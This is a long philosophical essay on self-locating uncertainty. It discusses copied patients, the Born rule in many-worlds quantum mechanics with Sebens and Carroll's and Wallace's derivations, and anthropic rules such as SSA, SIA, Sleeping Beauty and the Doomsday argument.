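dadadarren doesn't dispute that half of all the copies are L, but says that this is a fact about all of them and gives no one person a reason to expect any particular frequency. One person at the end remembers being L every time. If a coin had landed heads 1,000 times in a row, something fantastically unlikely would have happened. Here the procedure was bound to produce somebody with that history, and in dadadarren's view it is simply who she is.

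Past results don't help predict the next round either. The woman who has always been L is about to be split again, and the new L and the new R will both remember 1,000 rounds as L. If both bet on L because of that record, one will win and one will lose. Adlam makes the related point that memories can single out a person across several rounds, but then her ignorance about those rounds is superficial. In a pure case, only the word "I" picks her out, and she sees only one result.

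Even the frequency among copies depends on what one counts. Another commenter, avturchin, imagined a box that turns one person into ten identical ones. The same ten people come out whether the box makes every copy from the original or each copy from the one before. In the first case, odds of a tenth each seem right. In the second, halving the odds at every step gives a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on.

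Bets are harder for dadadarren to explain away. Suppose you have been split twice, so there are four of you, LL, LR, RL and RR. You may say "I am LR" and win $1,000 if that is true, or "I am not LR" and win $999 if that is true. If all four say "I am LR", they win $1,000 in total, and if all four deny it, they win $2,997. benjamincosman would deny it and uses ordinary probabilities to explain why. dadadarren agrees that denying it is best for the group but insists that no strategy is better for *me*, and would claim to be LR simply to save effort.

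benjamincosman then put the question another way, with one split. Two machines stand in front of the two copies. L's machine pays $1,000 to anyone who presses "I am L", and R's pays $999 to anyone who presses "I am not L". So far, according to dadadarren, there is no right button to press. Now the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the machines. It lands tails, and they stay where they are. dadadarren accepts that pressing "I am L" is now the best choice, because chance has decided which machine each person faces. Nobody has moved, and the machines are the same as before.

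This is consistent, like Adlam's answer to the argument from certainty, but hard to accept. It means that in the hospital with 1,024 rooms, a woman who cares only about her own money has no more reason to bet that her door number isn't ten zeros than to bet that it is. Adlam can at least explain why nearly everybody would bet that it isn't. They care about all the copies equally, or almost equally.

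### What each answer costs

Supporters of indifference also have to accept some strange results, one of which Elga admits makes him uncomfortable. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as his own, and arranging for each to be tortured if it surrendered. On reading the message, he would conclude that he was probably one of these brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains that would suffer for *not* surrendering, Dr. Evil could then make millions, and the fate of the Earth would depend on who made more.

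More seriously, the principle makes it hard to believe some scientific theories. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, consider someone whose best science implies that most people with her evidence are hallucinating, perhaps because they are Boltzmann brains or simulations. If she follows the principle, she can't believe both that the science is right and that she is an ordinary person. They add that one natural way of avoiding scepticism would leave her confident that technology for putting people in vats would never work, however well its development was going.

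Dogramaci and colleagues therefore explore a bias against being deceived, and find that it can distort beliefs about ordinary coins. In their example, a woman lives on Monday in a green room and dies that night, and then somebody tosses a fair coin. After tails, a second woman is born on Tuesday in another green room. After heads, the second woman is born in a white room lit with green light, so the room's colour deceives her. Suppose that in each case a deceived woman gets a tenth of the probability of one who isn't deceived, and that heads and tails start out equal. The probabilities are then:

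| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 20/44 | 2/44 |
| Tails | 11/44 | 11/44 |

If the woman on Monday learns what day it is, her credence in heads should be 20/31, or about 65 per cent, although the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. With indifference, each entry would be a quarter and she would say one half. Dogramaci and colleagues show that a biased person can also get back to one half, by allowing for the possibility that she might never have existed and making it more probable after heads. (This is close to the Self-Indication Assumption, one of the anthropic rules.)

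On Adlam's approach, people first decide how probable each possible world is, then divide that probability among the people in it however they like. Learning where they are never changes the probabilities of the worlds, so the woman on Monday keeps her probability for the coin at one half. One method of this kind that Adlam mentions rules out a world only if nobody in it has your experience. Suppose a patient thinks it equally likely that the doctors either made 1,024 copies or made none and tossed a coin for each of the ten digits on her door. She then finds the number 0110100011. If there are copies, somebody was certain to see that number, and if there aren't, the chance was one in 1,024. By this method she should now be 99.9 per cent sure that there are copies. But any other number would have led her to the same conclusion, so she could have reached it before she opened the door. If she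 followed indifference, the number would not change her view of whether there are copies, which seems much more sensible.

### Does this ignorance count as randomness?

Nothing in the hospital happens by chance. If the doctors had woken everyone in one ward and then drawn lots for the rooms, each woman would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting any given room. Without a lottery, any odds she has are credences, not chances. Elga thinks reason requires the same odds anyway, so she should expect the same things as if there had been a lottery. Adlam thinks the odds reflect how much she cares about the various patients, and Gao thinks they don't exist.

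None of them disputes that she cannot work out her room number or that nearly all the numbers are patternless. They disagree only about whether she should expect her own to be patternless. Eagle's account of randomness doesn't help, because it depends on the probabilities that a theory supplies, and a complete theory of the hospital gives no probability for which patient she is. She has to add one, and even odds seem the most reasonable choice, mainly because the two alternatives handle bets and evidence badly. But that is a judgement about how she should think, and whether it is reasonable doesn't depend on there ever having been a coin in the building.

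## Branches of unequal weight in many-worlds quantum mechanics

Equal odds may be right for the patients in the hospital, but they would often be badly wrong in quantum physics. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that measurement never makes the wave function collapse, so Schrödinger's equation governs instruments and physicists as well as atoms. On this view, which physicists usually call the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of an experiment occurs, so its supporters have to explain why anyone should expect some results much more than others.

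### How one observer becomes several

Suppose an instrument flashes red or green depending on the state of a particle, and the particle starts in the combination

(1/10) red + (√99/10) green

The numbers in front are amplitudes. Their squares, 1/100 and 99/100, are the *weights* of the two parts. Schrödinger's equation is linear, which means that each part of a combination evolves as it would if the other were absent. If the particle were certain to give red, Alice, who is watching, would end up having seen red, and the same goes for green. The combination therefore evolves like this:

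(1/10) [red, Alice waiting] + (√99/10) [green, Alice waiting]
→ (1/10) [red, Alice has seen red] + (√99/10) [green, Alice has seen green]

Neither part of the final state contains an Alice who sees a blurred mixture of colours. Wallace (2026) makes the same argument in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* about a person who looks at Schrödinger's cat.

The two parts must also stop affecting each other. *The Quantum Many-Worlds Interpretation, Simply Told* (Odom, 2026) explains this with an atom that travels along two paths at once and makes a striped pattern on a screen. If a detector on one path is a single particle with two possible states, experimenters can read it in a way that brings the stripes back, so it has not settled which path the atom took. If the detector is a box of cold gas that the atom warms, the record of the path spreads through countless molecules, the walls of the box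 and the air outside, and nobody could ever recover it. After this process, called *decoherence*, each part evolves as if it were alone, and physicists call it a *branch*. Wallace adds that with anything as large as a cat, gravity alone soon spreads the record to the surroundings, and before long to the whole planet.

Suppose Alice knows the entire quantum state. She can calculate that there will be a woman who sees red on a branch of weight 1/100 and a woman who sees green on a branch of weight 99/100. In Bohmian mechanics, one further fact, the particle's position, would determine what she sees. In Everett's theory, there is nothing more to know about the world. Before the flash, Alice is in much the same position as Freya before the copying, and philosophers disagree in the same way about whether she has anything to be unsure of.

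### Why counting gives the wrong odds

If Alice treats the two branches as equally likely, she will give red a credence of one half. The Born rule gives red a probability of 1 per cent, and experiments agree with the Born rule.

Repeating the experiment makes the problem worse. After 100 flashes there is a branch for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of colours, and, as in the hospital example, more than 99.99 per cent of the sequences contain between 30 and 70 reds. By the Born rule, Alice should expect about one red, and all the sequences with 30 or more reds have a combined weight of about 10⁻³⁵. Hsu (2015) points out in *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* that if we count each observer once, almost all the physicists in such a universe find that the Born rule fails.

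Copying explains why Alice can't predict the next flash, but the list of sequences is the same whether red has a weight of 1/100 or 1/2, so copying gives her the same odds for every experiment with two results. It also leads her to expect a record that is patternless in the strict sense, because most sequences on the list are. But when red has a weight of 1/100, a typical record under the Born rule contains so few reds that about 800 binary digits are enough to describe 10,000 flashes.

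Quantum mechanics doesn't supply a number of branches to count. If there were 99 green branches for every red one, counting would give the right answer, much as the hospital could make three copies in rooms marked 1 for each copy in a room marked 0. Odom's warm gas could be in any of a huge number of microscopic states, and he says it is a matter of taste whether we call these one branch or many. According to Wallace, looking at finer details may turn a description with 100 branches into one with 10,000, and there is no reason to expect the ratios between the numbers of branches to stay even roughly the same.

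Giving each branch equal probability causes trouble even when the number of branches is clear. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll, 2015) gives an example in which Alice's instrument measures a particle with equal weights for up and down. If the result is up, Bob's instrument then measures another particle, which splits the "up" branch in two. Alice hasn't looked at anything yet. Just after the first measurement, one branch in two has "down", and after Bob's, one in three does. By this rule, her credence in "down" should fall from a half to a third, although nothing has happened to her or her instrument.

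Simon Saunders, in *The Everett Interpretation* (2021), reports Wallace's proof that this naive counting conflicts with the axioms of probability. The example suggests why, since the rule gives "down" a half if we apply it to each split in turn, but a third if we apply it to all the histories at the end. *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) argues instead that equal odds for every branch are the only odds that could arise naturally in Everett's theory, so if they lead to nonsense, the theory is false. That is a reasonable challenge, and Everettians can't meet it just by rejecting counting. They also need a positive reason to use the weights.

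### The sleeping pill

The physicist Lev Vaidman clarified the question about odds with a thought experiment that goes back to his 1998 paper *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron*. Alice takes a sleeping pill before the flash. While she sleeps, a machine moves her to one room if the flash is red and to another if it is green. The rooms look the same from inside. When she wakes, she doesn't know which room she is in, even if she knows the exact quantum state of the universe.

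This case is Tegmark's hospital with a quantum event in place of the doctors. In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation?* (2022), Vaidman says that an Everettian observer has no use for the probability that any given result will occur, since she knows that all of them will, but that she can still ask how probable it is that she is in a world with a particular result. He postulates that this probability is proportional to the world's "measure of existence", which is its weight. On this postulate, the sleeper should be 99 per cent confident that she is in the green room.

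One of his reasons for the postulate is that when a world splits, the probability of being in it should equal the sum of the probabilities of being in the worlds it splits into. Weights meet this condition because the weight of a branch is the sum of the weights of its parts, but counting branches equally doesn't, as Alice and Bob's case shows.

The philosopher David Albert objected that this uncertainty "comes too late, if it comes at all". Physicists want to know what to expect before an experiment, and Alice becomes unsure only afterwards. *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) replies that the mere possibility of being unsure afterwards gives her good reason to act beforehand. If both sleepers would want to have bet on green, she should bet on green before she takes the pill. Carroll and Sebens (2013), in *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty*,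 similarly think people may talk as if results simply happened with the Born probabilities, because all their successors should use those probabilities. This seems a good answer about how to bet, but it doesn't give Alice anything to be unsure of before the flash, and Carroll and Sebens accept that.

### Sebens and Carroll's derivation

Sebens, a philosopher, and Carroll, a physicist, argue that an observer doesn't need a sleeping pill to be uncertain which branch she is in. An ordinary instrument decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a brain takes tens of milliseconds to register anything, so every observer spends a short time not knowing the result after the world has branched. She can't reason in that time, but there is still a fact about how confident she ought to be in each possible result.

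To find the odds, they use what they call the *Epistemic Separability Principle*. In the quantum case, it implies that the credence Alice should give to a result on her instrument depends only on the joint state of Alice and the instrument. Physicists describe the state of part of a larger system with a *reduced density matrix*, which here lists the possible readings with their weights.

Suppose first that red and green have equal weights, and that a second screen, which Alice also hasn't seen, shows a playing-card symbol. There are two ways to wire it:

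| Wiring | One branch | The other branch |
|---|---|---|
| A | red, heart | green, diamond |
| B | red, diamond | green, heart |

The argument is then:

1. The joint state of Alice and the coloured light is the same in A and B, so green has the same probability in both.
2. The joint state of Alice and the card screen is also the same in A and B, so the heart has the same probability in both.
3. In A, the heart is on the red branch, so red and the heart are equally probable. In B, the heart is on the green branch, so green and the heart are equally probable.

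Putting these together, with subscripts for the wiring,

P_A(red) = P_A(heart) = P_B(heart) = P_B(green) = P_A(green)

so red and green each have a probability of one half. If the weights were 1/100 and 99/100, step 2 would fail, because the heart would have a weight of 1/100 in A and 99/100 in B.

For unequal weights, Sebens and Carroll follow the physicist Wojciech Zurek and split the heavier branch into equal parts. A screen could show the number 1 on the red branch and go into an equal combination of the numbers from 2 to 100 on the green branch. Squared amplitudes add, so the green weight of 99/100 divides into 99 parts of weight 1/100. Counting the red branch, there are now 100 branches of equal weight.

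Suppose the wiring were changed so that red went with 7, one of the green numbers, and green went with all the others. Alice and the light would be in the same joint state as before, and so would Alice and the number screen. Red and 7 would therefore each keep their original probability. They are on the same branch in the new wiring, so they are equally probable there, and therefore also in the original wiring. The same argument works for every green number, so all 100 branches are equally probable. Green has 99 of them, so its probability is 99 per cent. Adding the screen didn't change the joint state of Alice and the light, so green had the same probability without it.

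Strictly, this works only when the ratio of the weights is a ratio of whole numbers, but such ratios come as close as we like to any other. The proof uses branches to compare weights. It doesn't imply that there really are 99 green branches, and the odds would be the same if nobody ever connected the screen.

The principle also explains why someone who might be either of two classical copies should give them equal odds, provided we assume that a subsystem's location doesn't matter. If we swap Dr. Evil's battlestation with its exact replica, we get back the same world, so he must be equally confident of being in either. An advantage of the principle is that it gives equal odds in his case and unequal odds in Alice's.

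McQueen and Vaidman (2019), in *In Defence of the Self-Location Uncertainty Account of Probability*, reach the same odds from symmetry and locality. In a simple version of this kind of argument, a particle is spread equally over 100 boxes, each with its own Alice asleep beside it. By symmetry, the probability of finding the particle in box 1 is 1/100. Somebody then moves the contents of the other 99 boxes into a single box elsewhere. By locality, this cannot change the probability at box 1, so the probability for the combined box must be 99/100. McQueen and Vaidman add that people who believe in collapse can give a similar proof.

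Both arguments depend on a claim about what is irrelevant. Sebens and Carroll say their principle is well motivated but not certain, and they restrict its general form to changes that don't create more copies of the observer elsewhere. Splitting the green branch into 99 parts does create more copies of Alice, but they reply that the restriction is there to stop new copies from automatically getting zero probability, which doesn't happen in this case. Friederich and Dawid, in *Self-Locating Beliefs Won't Move Everett's Mountain*, object that the principle is implausible given the assumption Sebens and Carroll use to motivate it. Their suspicion is understandable, since it is odd to insist that a distant measurement has nothing to do with Alice if it can turn one Alice into two. But anyone who thinks the number of Alices matters needs to say what that number is, and in realistic cases there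 is no such number. So the derivation seems to show that if Alice should have any particular odds, they should be the Born rule's.

### One Alice or two?

All this assumes that there are already two Alices before either has seen the flash. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, asks why we should believe that. Leaving out the amplitudes, we can write the state before she looks in two ways:

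[Alice waiting] × ([red] + [green])
= [Alice waiting] × [red] + [Alice waiting] × [green]

The expressions are equal for the same reason that 3 × (2 + 5) equals 3 × 2 + 3 × 5, and that equality doesn't imply that there are two threes. Kent finds it simpler and more natural to say that there is one Alice, who hasn't yet interacted with the instrument and has no location to be unsure of.

Sebens and Carroll acknowledge that the mathematics permits both pictures. They prefer two Alices because deciding system by system what has branched is arbitrary. A tiny piece of the instrument may be in the same state on both branches, so whether it has branched would depend on whether we considered it alone or as part of the instrument. A drawback of their choice is that events in the Andromeda galaxy constantly split people on Earth. Kent asks when the split happens, since relativity has no universal instant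 at which a distant measurement could split everybody. Sebens and Carroll suggest that the number of copies may depend on the frame of reference while the odds do not.

Kent also asks what Alice would be ignorant of if dividing the state into branches is partly a matter of convenience. This worry seems less serious, because Alice can wonder whether the light in front of her flashed red even if nobody can say exactly how many branches there are, just as a lost walker can wonder whether she is on the north side of a mountain range without an exact count of its mountains. Kent's further point is harder to dismiss. If someone did find an objective rule for dividing the state into branches, Kent thinks it would be simpler to suppose that nature picks one branch at random, using the Born weights, and makes only that one real.

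Kent's first question hardly arises for a real Alice. Light from the instrument reaches her body within nanoseconds, so her body differs slightly between the two branches for the rest of the tens of milliseconds before she knows the result. There are then two Alices on anybody's way of counting. But the proof with the card screen requires her to be in exactly the same state on both branches, which she no longer is. Gao (2025) finds a similar tension in McQueen and Vaidman's proof, which seems to need an observer who has branched, so that there are two of her, and also one who hasn't, so that the odds follow. Supporters could plausibly answer that a few displaced molecules in Alice's skin have no bearing on what she should believe, but that is one more judgement about what is irrelevant.

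### Can anyone be on a branch and not know which?

Gao (2026), in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?*, makes a more sweeping claim, that no physical system can both belong to a branch and be unsure which branch it belongs to. The argument goes as follows:

1. An observer who is unsure which branch she is on must be on one, so her physical state must record the result.
2. She must also not know the result.
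3. So she must consist of a memory that holds the record and a decision-making part that has no access to it.
4. The memory is on a branch, but it has no beliefs, so it can't be unsure of anything.
5. The decision-making part can be unsure, but it is in the same state on both branches, so it isn't on either.
6. If the two parts share information, she knows the result. If they don't, they aren't a single thinker.

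In Gao's view, the sleeping pill only keeps the two parts separate.

The premise that most needs scrutiny is that an observer is on a branch only if her own state records the result or is suitably correlated with it. Being somewhere doesn't usually require such a record. A passenger asleep on the train to York is on that train even if nothing in her head records its destination. Gao answers that her position is a physical fact about her, whereas in Everett's theory only a record of the result could put an observer on one branch rather than another. But which flash she is about to see is also a physical fact, and it could put her on a branch too. The two parts of the state no longer affect each other, so it is already settled that the waiting Alice in the red part will see red.

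One suggestion is that Alice's surroundings place her on a branch. Gao replies that the larger system of Alice and her surroundings would then contain the result, and so could not be unsure of it. This reply treats containing a record as the same thing as knowing its contents, but a person can carry an unopened letter without knowing what is in it. Gao accepts that people can be ignorant of ordinary facts in this way, but says that branches are different because the record is what makes it true that Alice is on one, which is again the disputed premise.

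Gao's treatment of ordinary copying makes the premise look even weaker. Gao accepts that people who have been copied are unsure which copy they are, because nothing in their physical state indicates it. So an observer can evidently be one particular copy without any internal record of which one. Showing that the same isn't true of branches would take a further argument, and the only one available seems to be Kent's, that two identical terms in an equation may not be two people. If Kent is right, no observer is unsure which branch she is in until the result has left some trace on her, but after that she may well be unsure.

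### Odds without uncertainty

Other Everettians do not rely on this brief period of ignorance. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch tried to derive the Born rule from principles of rational choice, and Wallace (2005), in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, simplified the proof. Wallace points out that just calling the weights "probabilities" explains nothing, since we could equally well give them any other name. He therefore defines "more likely" in terms of choices, so that Alice judges one event more likely than another if she would rather bet on it for the same prize.

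He then assumes very little about her preferences. If she finds A at least as likely as B and B at least as likely as C, she finds A at least as likely as C. She regards at least one event as possible, and in her view adding outcomes to an event never makes it less likely. The proof also requires that measurements with any combination of weights are available and, most importantly, that events of equal weight are equally likely, a rule called *equivalence*.

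Alice can compare the example with a measurement that has 100 results, each of weight 1/100. By equivalence, these results are equally likely, and red is as likely as any one of them. Green is as likely as any 99 of them together. She must therefore bet as if red had a probability of 1 per cent.

Wallace argues that equivalence would be unacceptable as a rule of reason if there were only one world, but is defensible if there are many. Suppose that red and green have equal weights, and Alice can choose a bet that pays £100 on red or one that pays £100 on green. After paying out, the machine erases every trace of the colour. Both bets can lead to the same quantum state, in which a richer Alice has half the weight and a poorer one has the other half. If the quantum state is all there is, she has no reason to prefer either bet. In a single world, one bet would win and the other would lose, so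 she might have a reason to prefer one even if she couldn't know it.

In Wallace's view, the proof works whether Alice is unsure which successor she will become or is certain that she will have both and must weigh up their interests. But this leaves the question of why she should weigh those interests by quantum weight. Five copies who weighted each other's interests by body mass would not be breaking any rule of logic. *Probability, Self-Location, and Quantum Branching* (2022) goes further, arguing that if probability applies to measurement results at all, it must measure uncertainty about one's location, that branching doesn't have enough structure for this, and that decision theory doesn't help. Wallace's side has one good reply, which is that weights are part of the physics in a way that numbers of branches are not. That makes weights a natural thing to care about, but it doesn't show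 that ignoring them would be irrational.

Saunders tries to rescue branch counting in *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022). He divides the state into branches of equal weight and compares their numbers, much as Ludwig Boltzmann counted equally sized states of a gas. A coarse division may give one red branch and 99 green ones, and a finer one 10 and 990, but the ratio always matches the Born rule. Sebens and Carroll's proof uses a similar division, but Saunders uses his to say what probability is, not what an observer should believe before she looks. The method solves the problem of unstable ratios, but it leaves open why branches of equal weight should count equally, so it doesn't answer a critic who doubts that weight has anything to do with probability.

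The simplest approach is to postulate the Born rule. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) does this by adding a law that the weights are the objective probabilities of which record will be local to a future observer. It argues that collapse theories also postulate the Born rule, so Everettians don't need to give a deeper explanation than anyone else.

Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, reject this comparison. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43 per cent is a fraction, and it becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble in a suitable way. Collapse is a kind of draw, but in Everett's theory every branch exists and there is no draw. They also argue that an axiom of physics can't assign probabilities to branches, because branches aren't among the basic ingredients of the theory. Doing so would be like deriving the existence of tables from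 chemistry and then adding an axiom that they must all be yellow.

The marbles are a strong argument against calling Alice's result a matter of chance in the ordinary sense. Sebens and Carroll, however, claim only that the weights fix her credences. Adlam and Barandes answer that credences also need a process that selects something, as Adlam argued about copies in general. But physics does not need odds for the hospital, whereas nearly all the evidence for quantum mechanics consists of results that occur as often as the Born rule predicts, in some cases to 13 decimal places.

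### Wallace's defence in 2026

Wallace now presents many worlds as a consequence of quantum mechanics rather than as one interpretation among several. His main argument is that the alternatives don't reproduce enough of physics. Bohmian mechanics and the leading collapse theories work for slow particles when no light or other radiation is involved. But most quantum predictions depend to some extent on quantum field theory, and nobody has extended either approach far enough to reproduce those predictions.

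Wallace thinks that if we accept many worlds, ignorance of our own location is everywhere, because almost everything we believe outside fundamental physics is a belief about where we are in a branching reality. He identifies objective probabilities with branch weights. He thinks this may make it possible to derive the Principal Principle, which links chance to credence, from much weaker assumptions than before. On this account, Alice's 1 per cent is a feature of the world, like a radium atom's chance of decay, even though the world is deterministic.

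Wallace adds that philosophers shouldn't reject a successful theory because it conflicts with their prior ideas about probability, any more than they should reject relativity because of their ideas about time. This is good advice in general, but it doesn't quite answer Adlam and Barandes, who object that without the Born rule Everett's theory loses its connection to the experiments that made quantum mechanics successful. Wallace can cite his own derivation of the rule, so the case for many worlds still depends on whether that derivation, or another one, works.

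### Observers who see the Born rule fail

Even if one of the derivations is correct, observers on some branches will see results that the Born rule makes almost impossible. Everett called these branches *maverick*. After 100 flashes, a woman on a branch of weight 10⁻²⁰⁰ has seen red every time. She certainly exists in Everett's theory, along with an enormous number of others who have seen 30, 40 or 50 reds, whereas in a theory with real chances she would almost certainly never exist.

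Everett tried to dismiss the maverick branches by imagining infinitely many measurements, because their total weight then shrinks to zero. Wallace, like Hsu, regards this as circular, since we can ignore a branch for having a tiny weight only if we already know that weight is related to probability. Wallace also points out that defining probability as a long-run frequency raises the same problem in a single world, where a misleading run of results is improbable but not impossible.

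If Sebens and Carroll's principle is right, then before she looks at the results, Alice should have almost no credence that she is on a maverick branch, however many such branches there are. The unlucky women on those branches still exist, and after 100 flashes they are the majority if we count sequences, but on this principle even they should not have expected to be there.

Hsu objects that arguments like this assume from the start that the reasoner is on a well-behaved branch, where instruments work and decoherence proceeds as usual. On some maverick branches, decoherence would fail, or nothing like an ordinary world would emerge. We can't rule out life on such branches, because decoherence is so much faster than biological processes that it could be far slower without harming them. Hsu is right that the derivations don't explain why our past has followed the Born rule, because they start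 from a quantum state that Alice knows, and she could only have learned it from records she trusts. But any scientist has to trust her records, and a Bohmian physicist also has to assume that she doesn't live in one of the exceptional worlds.

Like the patient in room 0000000000, a woman who has seen 40 reds in 100 flashes has good reason to conclude, wrongly, that either the particles were not in the state she thought or quantum mechanics is false. If she publishes, other physicists on her branch who check her records will find them accurate. If the Born rule is right, they should expect about one red in 100 flashes when they repeat the experiment, though some of their successors will see 40 again.

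## Which outcomes an observer should expect to see

In Everett's theory, some observer sees 40 reds in 100 flashes whether red has a weight of 1/100 or 1/2. If a physicist who saw 40 reds learned only that somebody sees that result, she would have no reason to prefer either weight. Nick Bostrom's *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002) showed that the same problem arises without branches in any universe that is large and random enough.

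Black holes emit radiation at random, and each has a tiny probability of emitting a brain in the middle of any given experience. In an infinite universe with infinitely many black holes, every possible human experience therefore happens somewhere. Suppose two theories describe such a universe but differ on the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. In one it is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the value astronomers have measured, and in the other it is 3.1. Under both theories, somebody somewhere is certain to read 2.7 on an instrument. Evidence supports a theory only if it is more probable under that theory than under its rivals, so the fact that somebody reads 2.7 supports neither, and further measurements would not help.

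Assuming that our instruments work wouldn't help, because random processes would also produce working instruments next to real pockets of radiation at 2.7 degrees. Bostrom finds the conclusion absurd, since cosmologists do learn things from telescopes. He thinks the argument leaves out part of the evidence, because astronomers know that *they* read 2.7, not just that somebody does. If the true temperature is 3.1, only the tiny share of observers who are deluded or live in one of these rare pockets will read 2.7. If it is 2.7, nearly everyone who looks will read it. So an astronomer who reasons as if she were chosen at random from all observers will find her own reading far more probable on the 2.7 theory.

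The cosmologist Don Page makes a similar complaint in *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* (2014) about theories on which every possible observation exists. Such a theory would fit any result, which Page calls "too cheap". Page proposes that the probabilities a theory gives to all the observations it predicts should add up to 1. A theory that predicts every possible observation will then give most of them very low probability.

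### Seven ones in ten

Suppose a patient knows that she is in one of two hospitals. In both, the machine turns every sleeper into ten people each night for ten nights, so each hospital ends up with 10 billion patients. In the even hospital, five of every ten people wake in rooms marked 1 and five in rooms marked 0. In the lopsided hospital, nine wake in rooms marked 1 and one in a room marked 0. The patient's record has seven ones and three zeros.

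Some patient is certain to have such a record in either hospital, so that fact tells her nothing. But the share of patients with seven ones is different:

even: 120 × 0.5¹⁰ = 11.7%

lopsided: 120 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1³ = 5.7%

where 120 is the number of orders in which seven ones and three zeros can come. If she reasons as if she were a random pick from the patients, her record is about twice as probable in the even hospital. If she began with equal credence in the two hospitals, she should now be 67 per cent confident that she is in the even one. She would get the same answer from the exact order of her digits, because the 120 cancels. With 70 ones after 100 nights, the odds would be about 1,260 to one.

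She may still be wrong, since 574 million patients in the lopsided hospital have seven ones. Under Bostrom's rule, someone who knows that 11.7 per cent of the people she might be have a certain record should, before she looks, be 11.7 per cent confident that she has it. The rule doesn't require souls to be randomly assigned to bodies, and Bostrom compares it to the Principal Principle.

This seems a better reason than any betting argument for thinking that the indifference principle, or something close to it, is more than a matter of taste. If the patient could divide her credence among the people in a hospital however she liked, she could make any record fit either hospital. But the credences don't have to be equal for evidence to count. An Everettian who uses quantum weights can also learn from experiments, because if red has a weight of 1/100, the women who see 40 reds have almost no weight.

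### One patient or two

Both hospitals in that example have the same number of patients. Disagreement begins when the number is uncertain. Suppose the doctors toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake one patient, in room 1. If it lands tails, they copy her and wake two people with the same memories, one in each of rooms 1 and 2, which look alike. When a patient wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

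There are two well-known rules for such cases. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, works through both.

Under Bostrom's *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist in your *reference class*, the group you compare yourself with. Each possible world keeps the probability an outsider would give it, and you divide that probability among the people in it. With the patients as the reference class, heads stays at one half, and the two rooms after tails share the other half.

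Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), you should weight your credence in each world by the number of observers in your situation it contains. Two patients wake after tails and one after heads, so tails gets twice the credence of heads.

| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, room 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, room 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, room 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If the patient then learns that she is in room 1, she can rule out the last row. Her credence in heads rises to 2/3 under SSA and to 1/2 under SIA.

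The same problem can arise for one person at different times. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga made famous in 2000, a woman goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday without knowing what day it is. If a fair coin landed heads, she then sleeps until the experiment is over. If it landed tails, a drug makes her forget Monday, and she wakes again on Tuesday. Monday and Tuesday take the place of rooms 1 and 2, and the numbers in the table are the same.

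People who answer one half argue that waking has taught her nothing, because she gave heads one half on Sunday and knew she would wake whatever happened. People who answer one third, as Elga did, argue that if she learns it is Monday, she should give heads one half. The experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and nobody should be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads. Armstrong notes that both intuitions are attractive, but they conflict with each other under the ordinary way of revising credences. If she gives heads one half and splits the other half evenly between the two days she could wake under tails, learning that it is Monday raises her credence in heads to 2/3. David Lewis accepted that result in a reply to Elga.

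Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the frequency of heads depends on whether we count runs or wakings, as Armstrong points out. In 1,000 runs there are about 1,500 wakings. About half of the runs have heads, but only about a third of the wakings follow heads.

The rules SIA and SSA both lead to extreme opinions. Suppose Beauty wakes a million times after tails, with no memory of earlier wakings. Under SIA, she should be almost certain of tails when she wakes, and lower her probability for tails to one half if she learns that this is the first waking. Under SSA, she should give heads one half when she wakes, and become almost certain of heads if she learns that this is the first waking. The forum post *the unpresumptuous philosopher* concludes that a dislike of extreme certainty and huge changes of mind can't decide between the rules.

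### Who belongs in the reference class?

SSA doesn't give an answer until somebody specifies the reference class. Suppose the hospital has a caretaker who is awake whichever way the coin lands. If a patient includes him in her reference class, the fact that she is a patient and not the caretaker becomes evidence. Half of the people in the building are patients after heads, and two-thirds are after tails, so her credence in heads should be

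(1/2) / (1/2 + 2/3) = 3/7

With Ω people like the caretaker, the probability would be (Ω + 2)/(3Ω + 4). This is one half when Ω is 0 and about 33.6 per cent when Ω is 100, and it approaches one third as Ω grows. Armstrong calls this shift from SSA's answer towards SIA's puzzling, since the boundary of the class can seem arbitrary.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reply that the choice makes no difference to conclusions of any substance, provided the class is large enough for the question. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and has spent her whole life in a cell, where she learned about countries from books but never learned their populations. Being Welsh gives her evidence that a large share of people are Welsh. If she started with an even credence that Wales has more people than the United States, she should raise it to 3/4. She could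 compare herself with the people of Britain or of the world, because

Welsh share of the world = British share of the world × Welsh share of Britain

Using the larger class adds evidence about Britain's share without taking anything away from the conclusion about Wales.

This is a good answer in the Welsh case. In the hospital, however, the coin determines what share of the people in the building are patients, so a class that contains only patients is too small. If Alice were a patient and her class included everyone on Earth, Brewer and colleagues' formula would make her credence in heads just over one third. Their proposal makes the choice of class less arbitrary, but people who use SSA because they want to answer one half won't like this result.

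### Doomsday and Adam's deer

SSA also leads to the *Doomsday argument*, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated. About 70 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you are a random pick from all of them, your particular place in the order of births is 1,000 times more likely with a total of 200 billion. So even if you initially thought the long future was 100 times more probable than the short one, you should now think the short one ten times more probable.

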